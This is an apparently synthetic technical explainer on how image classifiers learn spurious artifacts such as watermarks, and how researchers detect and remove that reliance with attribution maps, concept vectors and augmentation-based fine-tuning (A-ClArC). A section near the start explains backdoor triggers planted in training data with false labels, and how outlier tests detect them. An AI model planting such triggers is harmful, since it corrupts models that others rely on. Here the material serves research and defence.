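# Removing a learned artifact from an image classifier by augmentation and fine-tuning, and testing the result

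## What a learned artifact is, and what invariance to it means

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Its developers train it by adjusting its weights until its scores match the labels on many example pictures. The network can learn to use anything in the pictures that helps predict the label. An *artifact* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as a watermark or the head of a shop mannequin. The *core feature* is the one that ought to decide the label, such as the bird in a picture rather than the water behind it. Researchers have developed several ways to remove a trained network's reliance on an artifact, and several tests of whether the removal worked.

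A well-documented case comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training images in its "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, which names carton factories or people to contact there. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, conjecture that the pattern came with the pictures from the web. They laid a half-transparent Chinese watermark over every image in ImageNet's validation set, the held-out images on which people usually report accuracy. The overall accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. In one of their examples, adding the watermark changes the prediction from goldfish to carton.

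The wording of the watermark was new to the network, so no particular string of characters causes the drop, but the look of the characters does matter. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports that the drop shrinks to 12.3 points with Korean text and to 6.1 points with the simple Chinese characters for the numbers one to six.

None of this is apparent from the 76.1% average. ResNet-50 does badly on the carton class (48%) because none of the carton images in the validation set has the watermark, but one class in a thousand hardly changes the average. Photographs of goldfish do not normally have Chinese text across them, so the opposite error can rarely occur.

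In other datasets the test images carry the same artifact as the training images, so relying on it raises the test score. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how classifiers in an image-recognition challenge recognised horses by a copyright tag. The tag was in both the training and test data, and organisers and participants overlooked it for years. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give such shared artifacts as a general reason why average accuracy overstates how well a network will do elsewhere.

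An artifact in the training data does not always become an artifact in the network. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) shows this with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in which 20% of the training images of one digit were coloured. Every network scored about 99% on a test set with the same colouring, so ordinary accuracy did not show which networks had learned the artifact. The networks differed on an *inserted test set*, in which every image has the artifact (papers often call it the poisoned test set). Accuracy barely dropped for some networks but fell to 10% for others, roughly what a network would get by naming the coloured digit every time.

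Such behaviour is usually named after Clever Hans, a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to the questioner's body language. It got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used the name for machine learning models that give the right answer for the wrong reason.

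### Clever Hans artifacts, backdoor triggers and adversarial examples

A *Clever Hans artifact* occurs naturally in correctly labeled images of one or a few classes, alongside the valid features. One example is the mannequin head in ImageNet's class "stole" (a kind of shawl), which is irrelevant to the class but appears with a real stole. Whether a feature counts as an artifact depends on what people expect the network to use. Anders and colleagues found a cluster of "swimming trunks" images that all contained bare male torsos. Torsos often appear with trunks, and a person has to decide that the network should not treat them as evidence of trunks.

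A *backdoor trigger* is a pattern that an attacker deliberately adds to training images, changing their labels to a target class. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small red square in a few training images that the attacker has labelled "dog". A network trained on this data classifies ordinary pictures normally but labels a horse as a dog when the square is in the picture. An attacker makes an *adversarial example* without tampering with the training data, by computing a change to one image that makes an already trained network misclassify it. The same change generally doesn't work on other images.

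The difference between the first two affects detection, as Anders and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They made two versions of the training set, both using the same 3-by-3-pixel patch. In the Clever Hans version, they put the patch on 25% of the airplanes. In the backdoor version, they put it on 10% of all images and relabelled those images "airplane". They trained a simple network on each version and ran an outlier test that Tran and colleagues had designed for backdoors. The test takes all training images with one label, computes the network's internal response to each, finds the direction in which these responses vary most, and scores every image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.

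They summarised the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the patch scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. The AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor, a perfect separation, and barely above 0.5, the level of chance, for the Clever Hans artifact. This is probably because a frog labelled "airplane" has only the patch to support its label, so the patch must outweigh everything else in the picture and the image ends up far from the real airplanes. In the Clever Hans case, the image with the patch does show an airplane, so the rest of the picture also supports the label.

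The experiment is small, and both networks classified fewer than half of the unaltered validation images correctly. The two versions also differ in more than their labels. Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, about 5,000 are patched in the backdoor version and 1,250 in the Clever Hans version. Still, the experiment shows that a clean result from this sort of outlier test is no evidence that a dataset is free of Clever Hans artifacts.

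Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that triggers differ fundamentally from natural features. They pasted hats onto cats in ImageNet without changing any labels, and hats then pushed the classifier's predictions on other images towards "cat". They also note that a tennis ball works as a trigger in ImageNet although nobody planted it. They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is just another feature. This seems right if we consider only the pixels. But the cases differ in how the pattern got into the data and whether the labels are true, and the false labels probably caused most of the effect in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The hat attack used correct labels, so it is much more like the mannequin head than the red square.

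### Activations, attribution maps and groups

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called its *activations*. Cutting the chain after some layer splits the network $f$ into a feature extractor $\varphi$, which turns an image $x$ into activations, and a head $g$, which turns those activations into class scores, so that $f(x) = g(\varphi(x))$. *Fine-tuning* a network means training it further, usually briefly and on altered data or with an altered objective, and often with the early layers frozen.

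An *attribution map* is a map of how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a common way to compute one, starts from the score of a class and works backwards. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the method divides it among the neurons $i$ in the layer below in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

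Each neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the layer above. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the values of all the pixels add up to the class score. If the high values for a carton image lie on the Chinese characters, the prediction relied mainly on those characters.

A *concept activation vector* (CAV) represents a concept wherever it appears in an image, unlike an attribution map, which concerns particular places. To compute a CAV for an artifact, a researcher collects the activations at one layer for images with and without the artifact, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The CAV is the classifier's weight vector $v$, which is perpendicular to the decision boundary. Delzer and Bender stress that both sets of images should come from the same class, because otherwise the direction mixes the artifact with the object. The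 dot product $\nabla g(a) \cdot v$ gives the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move from $a$ along the artifact direction.

The basic unit for test results is the *group*, the images that share both a class and the presence or absence of the artifact. Cartons without a watermark are one group, and goldfish with a watermark are another. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over all groups. Li and colleagues built a dataset, UrbanCars, that shows why this measure is needed. Each picture shows a city car or a country car on a background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.6%, weighted by how common each group was in the training set. On cars where neither the background nor the object matched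 the type, accuracy was 28.4%, which is 69.2 points lower. Such pictures make up only 0.25% of the training set, 20 images out of 8,000, so they barely affect the average.

Their rarity also makes them hard to measure. Delzer and Bender found that when the validation set has very few images from the rare groups, using it to choose between models or settings becomes unreliable.

### Prediction invariance and representation invariance

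Let $h$ be an *insertion function*, which takes an image without the artifact and returns the same image with it (finding the artifact and building $h$ is a task of its own). A network has *prediction invariance* if its output stays the same under insertion:

$$f(h(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ without the artifact.}$$

Anders and colleagues measure the departure from this ideal as an average over the set $X^-$ of images without the artifact:

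$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|} \sum_{x \in X^-} \lVert f(h(x)) - f(x) \rVert$$

$S$ is zero exactly when the outputs agree on all of those images. Accuracy on an inserted test set is a less strict measure, because the scores can change a lot without changing the top class.

*Representation invariance* is a property of the activations at a layer: they carry no information about whether the artifact is present. To make this precise, toss a coin $T$ for each image, insert the artifact if $T = 1$, and record the activations $a$. The layer is invariant if

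$$P(a \mid T = 1) = P(a \mid T = 0).$$

The coin is needed because the artifact goes with the class in the original training data, so the artifact could be predicted to some degree from a layer that encodes the class, even if the layer did not encode the artifact itself. A stricter condition is that $\varphi(h(x)) = \varphi(x)$ for each image $x$. It guarantees prediction invariance, because the head receives the same input for $x$ and $h(x)$. Equal distributions alone do not quite guarantee prediction invariance, since insertion could in principle swap the activations of different images and leave the overall distribution unchanged.

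Prediction invariance does not require representation invariance, and a model with two coordinates is enough to show it. Let $a = (a_1, a_2)$, where $a_1$ measures the core feature and $a_2$ is 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if it is absent. Let the head have weights 1 and 0:

$$g(a) = 1 \cdot a_1 + 0 \cdot a_2 = a_1$$

Inserting the artifact changes the activation from $(a_1, 0)$ to $(a_1, 1)$. The output is $a_1$ in both cases, so prediction invariance holds exactly, even though the artifact's presence can be read from $a_2$ without error. The CAV at this layer is $(0, 1)$ and the gradient of the head is $(1, 0)$, so their dot product is zero. The artifact has a clear direction in the layer, but the head does not use it.

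The leftover information hardly matters if the network stays as it is. But people often keep a feature extractor and train a new head on it for another task, and the new head may give $a_2$ a weight again. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) froze the features of DenseNet-161, a network trained on ImageNet, and trained only a new last layer on Caltech-256, a different set of object photographs. Some of the new outputs responded to Chinese watermarks. Leaving out the 0.5% of features most sensitive to the watermark reduced this response considerably, and leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

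Representation invariance may also be undesirable for some classes. Bykov and colleagues note that the ImageNet classes most responsive to Latin text include "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a good clue. A layer with no information about text would make those classes harder to recognize. Representation invariance is also harder to establish than prediction invariance, because it requires a second classifier, called a probe, to look for the artifact in the activations, and probes have limits.

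### Why deleting the affected images is often a poor remedy

Anders and colleagues object to deleting every training image that has the artifact and retraining, which they call the most naive approach, because it also discards valid examples. Deleting an image of a mannequin wearing a stole, for instance, also deletes an example of a stole. In the class "jigsaw puzzle", the artifact is a cutting pattern laid over the picture. For many images that pattern is the only thing that identifies them as puzzles, so deletion would remove much of the class. The loss matters most when data are already scarce.

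Deletion also works only if it removes the affected images wherever they are. Bykov and colleagues examined 20 networks trained on ImageNet and found that classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also respond to the watermark, which had seemed to affect only cartons. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to it. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of up to two billion web images that is used to train much larger models and is too big to search by hand.

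Deleting images also means retraining from scratch, because removing an image from the dataset does nothing to a network that has already learned from it. For a large model, this may take an enormous amount of compute. Deletion can still be reasonable with plenty of data and a small network. Anders and colleagues also mention discarding the images without the artifact if most images have it, since a feature present in every image cannot help to tell the classes apart. They prefer to keep all the images and insert the artifact into the other classes until it no longer predicts the label. A network can learn this by fine-tuning from its existing weights.

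## Describing the artifact so that it can be inserted

Before inserting an artifact into images of every class, a developer has to identify the training images that already contain it and use them to build the insertion function $h$. Mistakes at this stage carry over into the corrected network, because fine-tuning makes the network insensitive to whatever $h$ inserts, even if that is only part of the artifact or something else.

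### Finding and labelling the affected images

ImageNet is too large to inspect image by image. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, reduces the work by grouping attribution maps instead of images. If a network recognises most garbage trucks by their shape and some by a watermark, the maps for that class should fall into two groups.

SpRAy handles one class at a time. It computes an attribution map for each training image in the class and links each map to the few others that resemble it most, which produces a graph. It then takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix and uses them as coordinates for the images. Images connected by many links end up close together, so an ordinary clustering algorithm can group them. A person then looks at the groups. In the class "garbage truck", one group consisted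 of images with the same watermark, and their maps had high values on the watermark.

With 1,000 classes, even looking at the groups takes a long time. Anders and colleagues therefore added a score that ranks the classes:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

Here $\mathbb{K}$ is a set of clusterings of the same class, for example with different numbers of clusters, and $R(C)$ measures how far apart the clusters in $C$ lie relative to their own spread. A high $\tau$ means the network relies on clearly different evidence for different images of the class. On ImageNet, "laptop" stood out, and it contains a large cluster of pictures that show a laptop lid rendered from the same angle on a white background and differ only in the printed pattern.

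To test the ranking, they checked by eye for artifacts in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. $\tau$ agreed well with their judgement in the top 20 but did about as well as chance in the other two sets. Even some of the lowest 20 classes contained artifacts, so a low score does not show that a class is free of them.

The coloured MNIST digits show the same thing in a setting where the right answer is known. Anders and colleagues ran that experiment for each digit in turn, with a different colour each time. SpRAy gave high scores to six digits (0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9). For five of these, the network had clearly learned the colour, since its accuracy fell below 30% when every test image had it. For the digit 1, the colour caused comparatively little confusion despite the high score. The worse error was on the digit 8, which scored close to zero although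 the network often mistook coloured digits for an 8. This was an easy case because a fifth of the class was affected, whereas a handful of affected images may be too few to form a cluster.

Even when a warning is correct, a person has to interpret it. In the class "swimming trunks", the bare torsos formed only the third most distinct of 32 clusters. The two more distinct clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks that happened to look alike.

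Another limit of pixel maps is that they look similar only if their high values are in similar places. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) found this in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* with a ResNet-50 trained on ISIC2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs. When they plotted the melanoma images by their pixel maps, the images with a dark circle from the microscope formed a group, because the circle is always in about the same place. Images with a ruler, which can lie anywhere, were scattered across the whole plot. They then ran SpRAy on the relevance values after the third of the network's four blocks, keeping only the highest value over all positions for each feature that the block computes. With the location discarded, the ruler images formed a cluster.

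Clusters usually provide only an initial, incomplete set of labels. Pahde and colleagues extend it by fitting a CAV $v$ to the images labelled so far and scoring every image $x$ by $v^\top \varphi(x)$, where $\varphi(x)$ is the image's activations at the chosen layer. A person checks the highest-scoring images that have no artifact label, corrects the labels and refits the vector. This worked for rulers in ISIC2019 and for pacemakers in CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. In both datasets, the examples from the top 1% of images without an artifact label contained the artifact. Scoring with a CAV generally identified affected images better than scoring with the best single neuron.

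### Inserting the artifact into pixels

When an artifact looks much the same in every picture, the simplest insertion function blends it into the image:

$$h(x) = a \cdot x + (1 - a) \cdot z$$

The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The image $z$ holds the artifact's pixels, and the mask $a$ gives the share of the original picture that remains at each point. Where $a = 1$, the picture stays as it was, and where $a = 0$ the artifact covers it completely. A half-transparent watermark has $a = 0.5$, so a dark pixel of brightness 0.2 under a white stroke of brightness 1 becomes $0.5 \cdot 0.2 + 0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.6$. (Some versions of the formula define the mask the other way round, which matters when reusing someone else's masks.)

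Anders and colleagues extracted their watermarks from affected images by hand. Pahde and colleagues automate this step with a CAV. They run LRP backwards from the score $v^\top \varphi(x)$ instead of from a class score, so the map shows which pixels make the image look affected. They threshold the map to get a mask, then use the mask to cut out the artifact and paste it onto other images. The masks need checking, because a poor one would leave out much of the artifact. For the microscope circle, the masks overlapped poorly with the true area because the networks respond mainly to the circle's border.

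Adding an artifact is generally easier than removing it. An opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath, so removing it means guessing what was there. This is one reason to insert the artifact everywhere instead of cleaning the images that have it.

The blending formula does not suit an artifact that changes from picture to picture. Mannequin heads appear in different places, sizes and poses, so no single $z$ represents them. A generative model can paint such an object into a picture, but changing the classifier's activations instead of the pixels takes less computation.

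### Inserting the artifact into activations

In this version, $x$ stands for the activations of an image at one layer, and $h$ turns them into the activations it might have had with the artifact. Anders and colleagues compute a CAV $v$ with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that seeks the widest possible gap between two groups, and scale it to length 1. Then they set

$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)\,x + vv^\top z$$

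where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the mean of the activations with the artifact. The matrix $vv^\top$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $v$, and $I - vv^\top$ keeps everything else. The function therefore discards the part of $x$ along $v$ and substitutes the corresponding part of $z$.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with $v = (1, 0)$, $z = (3, 0.5)$ and $x = (0.2, 1.4)$. The first term is $(0, 1.4)$ and the second is $(3, 0)$, so $h(x) = (3, 1.4)$. The first activation changes to the value typical of images with the artifact, while the second stays at 1.4 and the 0.5 in $z$ has no effect.

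The result depends heavily on $v$. An equivalent way to write the function is

$$h(x) = x + (v^\top z - v^\top x)\,v$$

which shows that it moves $x$ along $v$ until it is level with $z$. Now tilt the vector to $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ and keep everything else. Then $v^\top z = 2.7$ and $v^\top x = 1$, so $x$ moves by $1.7 \cdot (0.8, 0.6) = (1.36, 1.02)$ and ends at $(1.56, 2.42)$. The first activation covers only about half of the distance to 3, while the second, which should not have changed, rises from 1.4 to 2.42. If the second activation measures the core feature, the edit has altered it.

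The same formula removes the artifact if $z$ is the mean of the activations *without* it. Anders and colleagues build this removal function into the network as a correction that needs no fine-tuning. They note that it makes the strong assumption that all other concepts are encoded in directions perpendicular to $v$. The insertion function needs the same assumption because it also overwrites everything along $v$.

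### Choosing the layer

The best layer for describing an artifact depends on how complex the artifact is. Anders and colleagues computed $\tau$ at the input and at several layers of VGG-16, an older standard network. For the laptop lids, and for a grey border with a watermark in the class "mountain bike", $\tau$ was highest at the input. Both artifacts occupy roughly the same pixels in every affected picture, so pixel values describe them well. For "swimming trunks", $\tau$ peaked at layer 4, where the cluster of torsos appeared.

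They also mapped which pixels the vectors respond to. At layer 4, the vector for laptop lids responded to the whole outline of the lid, but at layer 10 only to its corners. By contrast, the vector for the mannequin head responded to both the head and the stole at layer 4, but almost exclusively to the head at layer 10. Deeper layers encode objects more independently of their position, which helps locate a head in varying poses but makes it harder to precisely locate an artifact whose position is fixed.

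The peak of $\tau$ is only a rough guide to the best layer. For the laptop lid, $\tau$ peaked at the input, but the removal function seemed to work best at layer 4. The best layer also depends on what the vector is used for. Pahde and colleagues could pick out X-rays with pacemakers using layers near the output, but not using early layers. Middle layers were better for locating timestamps within an image, and earlier layers were better for locating the microscope circle. The best layer for locating an artifact was not always the best for finding the images that contain it. It is therefore worth fitting vectors at several layers and comparing them on held-out labelled images.

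A quick check is to move the activations of many images along $v$ and measure the change in class probabilities. In ISIC2019, coloured band-aids occur next to benign moles, so inserting a band-aid should raise the probability a network assigns to that class. When Anders and colleagues added the vector at layer 10, the average probability rose from 0.51 to 0.94. Adding the vector at the input lowered it to 0.00, so that vector did not act like a band-aid. A rise is only weak evidence that a vector represents band-aids, because any feature typical of benign moles would also produce one.

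### The separating vector and the artifact's direction

There is a more basic problem with taking $v$ from a classifier. The weights that best separate two sets of activations need not point in the direction in which the artifact moves them. Let the activations of an image be

$$(s + d,\; d)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if it is absent, and $d$ is a *distractor*, some unrelated property such as the brightness of the picture. Inserting the artifact raises $s$ from 0 to 1 and changes nothing else, so the artifact's direction is $(1, 0)$. But the best separator is $(1, -1)$, since $(s + d) - d = s$ recovers the label exactly, whereas the first activation alone mixes the artifact with $d$. The weight of $-1$ does not mean that the artifact lowers the second activation. It is there to cancel the distractor.

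An image without the artifact and with $d = 2$ has activations $(2, 2)$, and with the artifact it would have $(3, 2)$. If $d$ averages zero, the mean activation of images with the artifact is $z = (1, 0)$. Scaling the separator to length 1 and using it in the insertion formula gives $(2.5, 1.5)$. An image with the artifact and $d = 1.5$ would have these activations, so the function has inserted the artifact but also changed the distractor.

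In this example, the formula gives the wrong answer even with the correct direction, $v = (1, 0)$. It gives $(1, 2)$ because it overwrites the whole first activation, including the part that comes from $d$. Adding the shift instead, $h(x) = x + (1, 0)$, gives the right answer. Overwriting is safe only if images without the artifact hardly differ from one another along $v$.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, analyse a more general version of this example, with independent noise in both activations. All vectors $(1, w)$ put the same distance between the averages of the two groups, so the choice of $w$ affects only the spread around them. If $d$ has variance $D$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the spread is smallest at

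$$w = -\frac{D}{D + \sigma^2}$$

This is $-1$ without noise, as above, and $-0.5$ when the noise and the distractor vary equally. They prove that the smaller spread improves the expected objective of logistic regression and, with enough samples, the expected margin of an SVM that separates the groups perfectly. The tilt therefore comes from classifying well, and more data will not remove it. Differences in scale between activations cause another error. If one activation's values are multiplied by 1,000, the artifact's shift in it is also multiplied by 1,000, but its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression is divided by 1,000.

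Their remedy is to reverse the regression. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, they predict each activation from the label. With two labels, the solution is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-}$$

where $\bar{a}^{+}$ is the mean of the activations with the artifact and $\bar{a}^{-}$ the mean without it. In the example this gives $(1, 0)$, because $d$ has the same average in both groups and cancels out. Anders and colleagues had already used this vector in a two-dimensional illustration, where they simply added it to the data points. It is also the single shift that brings unaffected points closest to affected ones in squared distance. For their neural networks, they switched to the SVM vector.

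To measure the benefit, Pahde and colleagues used datasets in which they controlled the artifact. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019 and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a dataset for estimating bone age. They also generated pictures of artificial birds with exchangeable parts. Since they could produce each image with and without the artifact, they knew the true shift it caused in the activations. The difference of means had a higher cosine similarity to this shift than the SVM vector did at each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, on all three datasets.

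They then used each vector to correct networks by fine-tuning with a penalty on sensitivity to $v$. They did not insert $v$ into activations, so the results support the insertion function only indirectly. The table shows accuracy when every test image has the artifact.

| Network | Images and artifact | No correction | SVM vector | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Skin lesions, timestamp | 28% | 36% | 69% |
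| VGG-16 | Hand X-rays, brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet-18 | Skin lesions, timestamp | 54% | 59% | 73% |
| ResNet-18 | Hand X-rays, brightness | 48% | 73% | 67% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Skin lesions, timestamp | 55% | 54% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Hand X-rays, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% |

The difference of means did better in five of the six cases. The exception was ResNet-18 on hand X-rays, where Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may correlate with the artifact's direction. The gains sometimes came with lower accuracy on images without the artifact. For ResNet-18 on skin lesions without the timestamp, accuracy fell from 84% to 76%. With real band-aids instead of artificial timestamps, the choice of vector made little difference to the accuracy of ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, which had hardly relied on the band-aids.

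The SVM vector remained better at detecting whether an image contains the artifact, so *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* uses SVM vectors to search for affected images. A developer may therefore want an SVM vector to find and label the images and a difference-of-means vector to insert the artifact.

### When the vector captures the wrong thing

The difference of means cancels a distractor only if the distractor is unrelated to the artifact. Anything that usually appears with the artifact in the example images ends up in the vector, regardless of how one computes it.

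Anders and colleagues found an extreme case in the class "stole", where some pictures have rounded corners. All of these pictures also show the same person in the same blue stole, so the examples don't determine whether the vector should represent the corners or the stole. A map of the pixels to which the vector responded looked right at both layer 4 and layer 10. But removing the vector's direction from the network at layer 10 mainly reduced the relevance of the blue stole, and the relevance of the corners increased. At layer 4, the correction did reduce the relevance of the corners. Because the map can look right even when the correction targets the wrong feature, it is worth also checking how the correction changes the attribution maps.

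For the class "ocarina" (a small wind instrument), the artifact is a coloured pattern. After fine-tuning with the vector inserted, the network still gave relevance to parts of the pattern. Anders and colleagues suggest that the pattern may vary too much between images, or that their examples did not represent it precisely enough. This failure could not be seen in the accuracy results. The corrected network was far more accurate than the uncorrected one on the inserted test set, but the researchers had made that test set by adding the same vector to the activations. The result shows that the network has become insensitive to the vector, which is of little use if the vector does not represent the artifact.

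Rounded corners are easy to draw onto any picture, so a developer can insert them into the pixels of clean images from many classes and average the change in activations, $\varphi(h(x)) - \varphi(x)$. Each pair shows the same picture with and without the artifact, so the person and the blue stole cancel out. The ocarina pattern is harder to treat this way if it varies as much as Anders and colleagues suspect.

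Shirt collars are even harder to describe. In Adience, a collection of face photographs, they are common on men and rare on women, and a network trained to classify gender used them as evidence for "male". Anders and colleagues had to fit the vector on male faces alone because too few female faces had collars. Fitting within one class keeps the class itself out of the vector, but this vector transferred poorly to women. It responded to collars less precisely, and in one picture it responded to long hair as if it were a collar. Even on men it responded slightly to uncovered ears, which often appear with collars. This is a serious weakness for an insertion function, because its purpose is to put the artifact into the classes that lack it.

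## Fine-tuning on images with the artifact inserted

A developer who has a working insertion function can add the artifact to images of every class, keep the correct labels and fine-tune the network on them. For example, an image of a goldfish with a Chinese watermark keeps the label "goldfish". A network that still relies on the watermark makes errors on such images, and fine-tuning reduces those errors.

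Anders and colleagues call this method augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC). *Class Artifact Compensation*, a summary from Fraunhofer HHI, where several of them work, lists it with three related corrections. One penalises the network during training for relying on the artifact, and the other two suppress the artifact while the network is in use.

### The procedure

A-ClArC starts from a trained network, a chosen layer $l$ and a set of images labelled for the presence of the artifact.

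1. Compute the activations of these images at layer $l$ and fit the insertion function $h$ to them.
2. Place a module directly after layer $l$. For each training image, whatever its class, the module applies $h$ with probability $p$ and otherwise passes the activations on unchanged.
3. Freeze layers 1 to $l$.
4. Train the remaining layers on the correct labels for a few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

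With $\varphi$ for the frozen layers, $g$ for the layers above them and $\ell$ for the classification loss, the training minimises on average

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(1-p)\,\ell\big(g(\varphi(x_i)),y_i\big)+p\,\ell\big(g(h(\varphi(x_i))),y_i\big)\Big]$$

and it may change only $g$. If $l = 0$, the function $h$ edits the pixels and every layer can change.

Anders and colleagues illustrate the effect with two classes of points in a plane and a logistic regression that separates them. The classes differ only in height. When an artifact shifts some points of class A to the right, the boundary between the classes tilts. Adding the same shift to some points of class B and continuing the training brings the boundary close to where it would be without the artifact.

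The lower layers have to stay frozen because $h$ describes the artifact as it appears in their activations. If they changed during training, $h$ might no longer insert anything that resembles the artifact. Delzer and Bender make the same point about the variant that projects the artifact out, where the network could learn to represent the artifact in a new direction and undo the correction.

Freezing the layers up to $l$ also leaves their activations unchanged, so a CAV at layer $l$ detects the artifact as well after the correction as before. Only the layers above $l$ learn to stop using the artifact, and a new head trained on $\varphi$ may pick it up again. Inserting the artifact into pixels allows all layers to change, but the training objective does not require the early layers to stop encoding the artifact if later layers can ignore it.

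### How often to insert the artifact

Suppose 20% of the images in class A and 1% of those in class B have the artifact. Seeing it multiplies the odds of A against B by 20, which adds $\ln 20 = 3.0$ to the log-odds. If $q$ is the natural rate in a class, inserting the artifact with probability $p$ raises the rate to

$$q + (1-q)\,p$$

because images that already have the artifact stay as they are. With $p = 50\%$, the rates become 60% in A and 50.5% in B. The artifact is now worth only $\ln(0.60/0.505) = 0.17$.

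The absence of the artifact is also evidence about the class, and inserting the artifact at a uniform rate does not change the strength of that evidence. Images without the artifact made up 80% of A and 99% of B. Insertion at 50% halves both shares, so their ratio stays the same and a missing artifact still adds $\ln(0.80/0.99) = -0.21$ to the log-odds of A. The difference in log-odds between an image with the artifact and one without it falls from 3.2 to 0.39.

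To make it zero, the developer has to choose a common rate $r$ and insert the artifact into each class with its own probability:

$$p = \frac{r-q}{1-q}$$

For $r = 50\%$, this gives 37.5% in A and 49.5% in B. Anders and colleagues suggest balancing the classes this way, though their algorithm uses a single $p$. The common rate cannot be lower than the highest natural rate, so if an artifact appears in 90% of one class, at most 10% of the training images can be without it.

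A high common rate makes errors in the artifact labels less harmful. Suppose the developer finds only half of the affected images in A and therefore estimates the natural rate at 10% when it is 20%. If they aim for 50%, they reach 55.6%, and the artifact is still worth about 0.11. If they aim for 20%, they reach 28.9%, and it is still worth 0.37. But a high rate also leaves fewer images without the artifact, which are most of what the network will see in use.

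### Coloured digits and ImageNet

Anders and colleagues first tried the method on the networks they had trained on coloured MNIST digits. They continued training with 20% of the images of each digit in the artifact's colour, so that the artifact was equally common in every class. All the networks, including those that had fallen to 10% accuracy, then classified fully coloured test images almost as well as test images with the original colouring. Here $h$ was the same function that had created the artifact, so the experiment shows that the method works when the insertion is perfect.

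For each artifact in ImageNet, they fine-tuned a separate copy of VGG-16 for 10 epochs on 100 of the 1,000 classes, with the artifact pasted into 20% or 50% of the training images. They also trained a control network from the same weights and with the same settings on unaltered images, because further training on a tenth of the classes changes the network even without an artifact.

On ordinary validation images, the corrected networks did about as well as the controls. With the artifact in every validation image, the results depended on the artifact:

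| Class and artifact | Corrected network against control on the inserted test set |
|---|---|
| Carton, Chinese watermark | Clearly better |
| Jigsaw puzzle, cutting pattern | Control collapses, corrected network reaches about 50% |
| Stole, mannequin head | Slightly better |
| Garbage truck, watermark | Hardly any difference |
| Carton, small Alibaba watermark | No visible difference |
| Stole, rounded corners | No visible difference |

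Where there was no clear gain, the control also lost little accuracy, so there was little to repair. The Alibaba watermark is small, appears in many classes and sits in a corner that random cropping may often have cut off during training. Even so, attribution maps for the garbage truck showed that the corrected network consistently gave the watermark less relevance than the original network, while the control's changes were scattered over edges throughout the picture. The watermark may have contributed to the score without often deciding the top class. For cartons, ordinary fine-tuning even increased the relevance of the Chinese characters and reduced that of the cartons.

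The 50% for jigsaw puzzles may be close to the best a classifier can do on this task. One of the puzzles in the class shows a panda, and its label is "jigsaw puzzle". When the method pastes the cutting pattern onto an ordinary photograph of a panda, the label remains "panda". Two nearly identical pictures can have different labels, so no classifier can get both right.

### Inserting the artifact into activations

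Anders and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with CAVs inserted at the input, at layer 4 and at layer 10, each with probability 50%. They did not use the projection formula that they had derived for this purpose. They mixed the activations and the vector half and half:

$$h(x) = 0.5\,x + 0.5\,v$$

The projection formula and the mixture give considerably different results in the earlier example with two activations, $x = (0.2, 1.4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$. The projection formula gave $(3, 1.4)$, which leaves the second activation unchanged. The mixture gives $(0.6, 0.7)$, which halves the second activation even though it is unrelated to the artifact.

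The corrected networks were far more accurate than the controls on activations altered in this way, for all four artifacts (the jigsaw pattern, a border around mountain bikes, the coloured pattern on ocarinas and the mannequin head). At the best layer for each artifact, they did nearly as well as on unaltered activations. The best layer was the input for the jigsaw pattern and layer 10 for the mannequin head. Without insertion, the corrected networks were as accurate as the controls.

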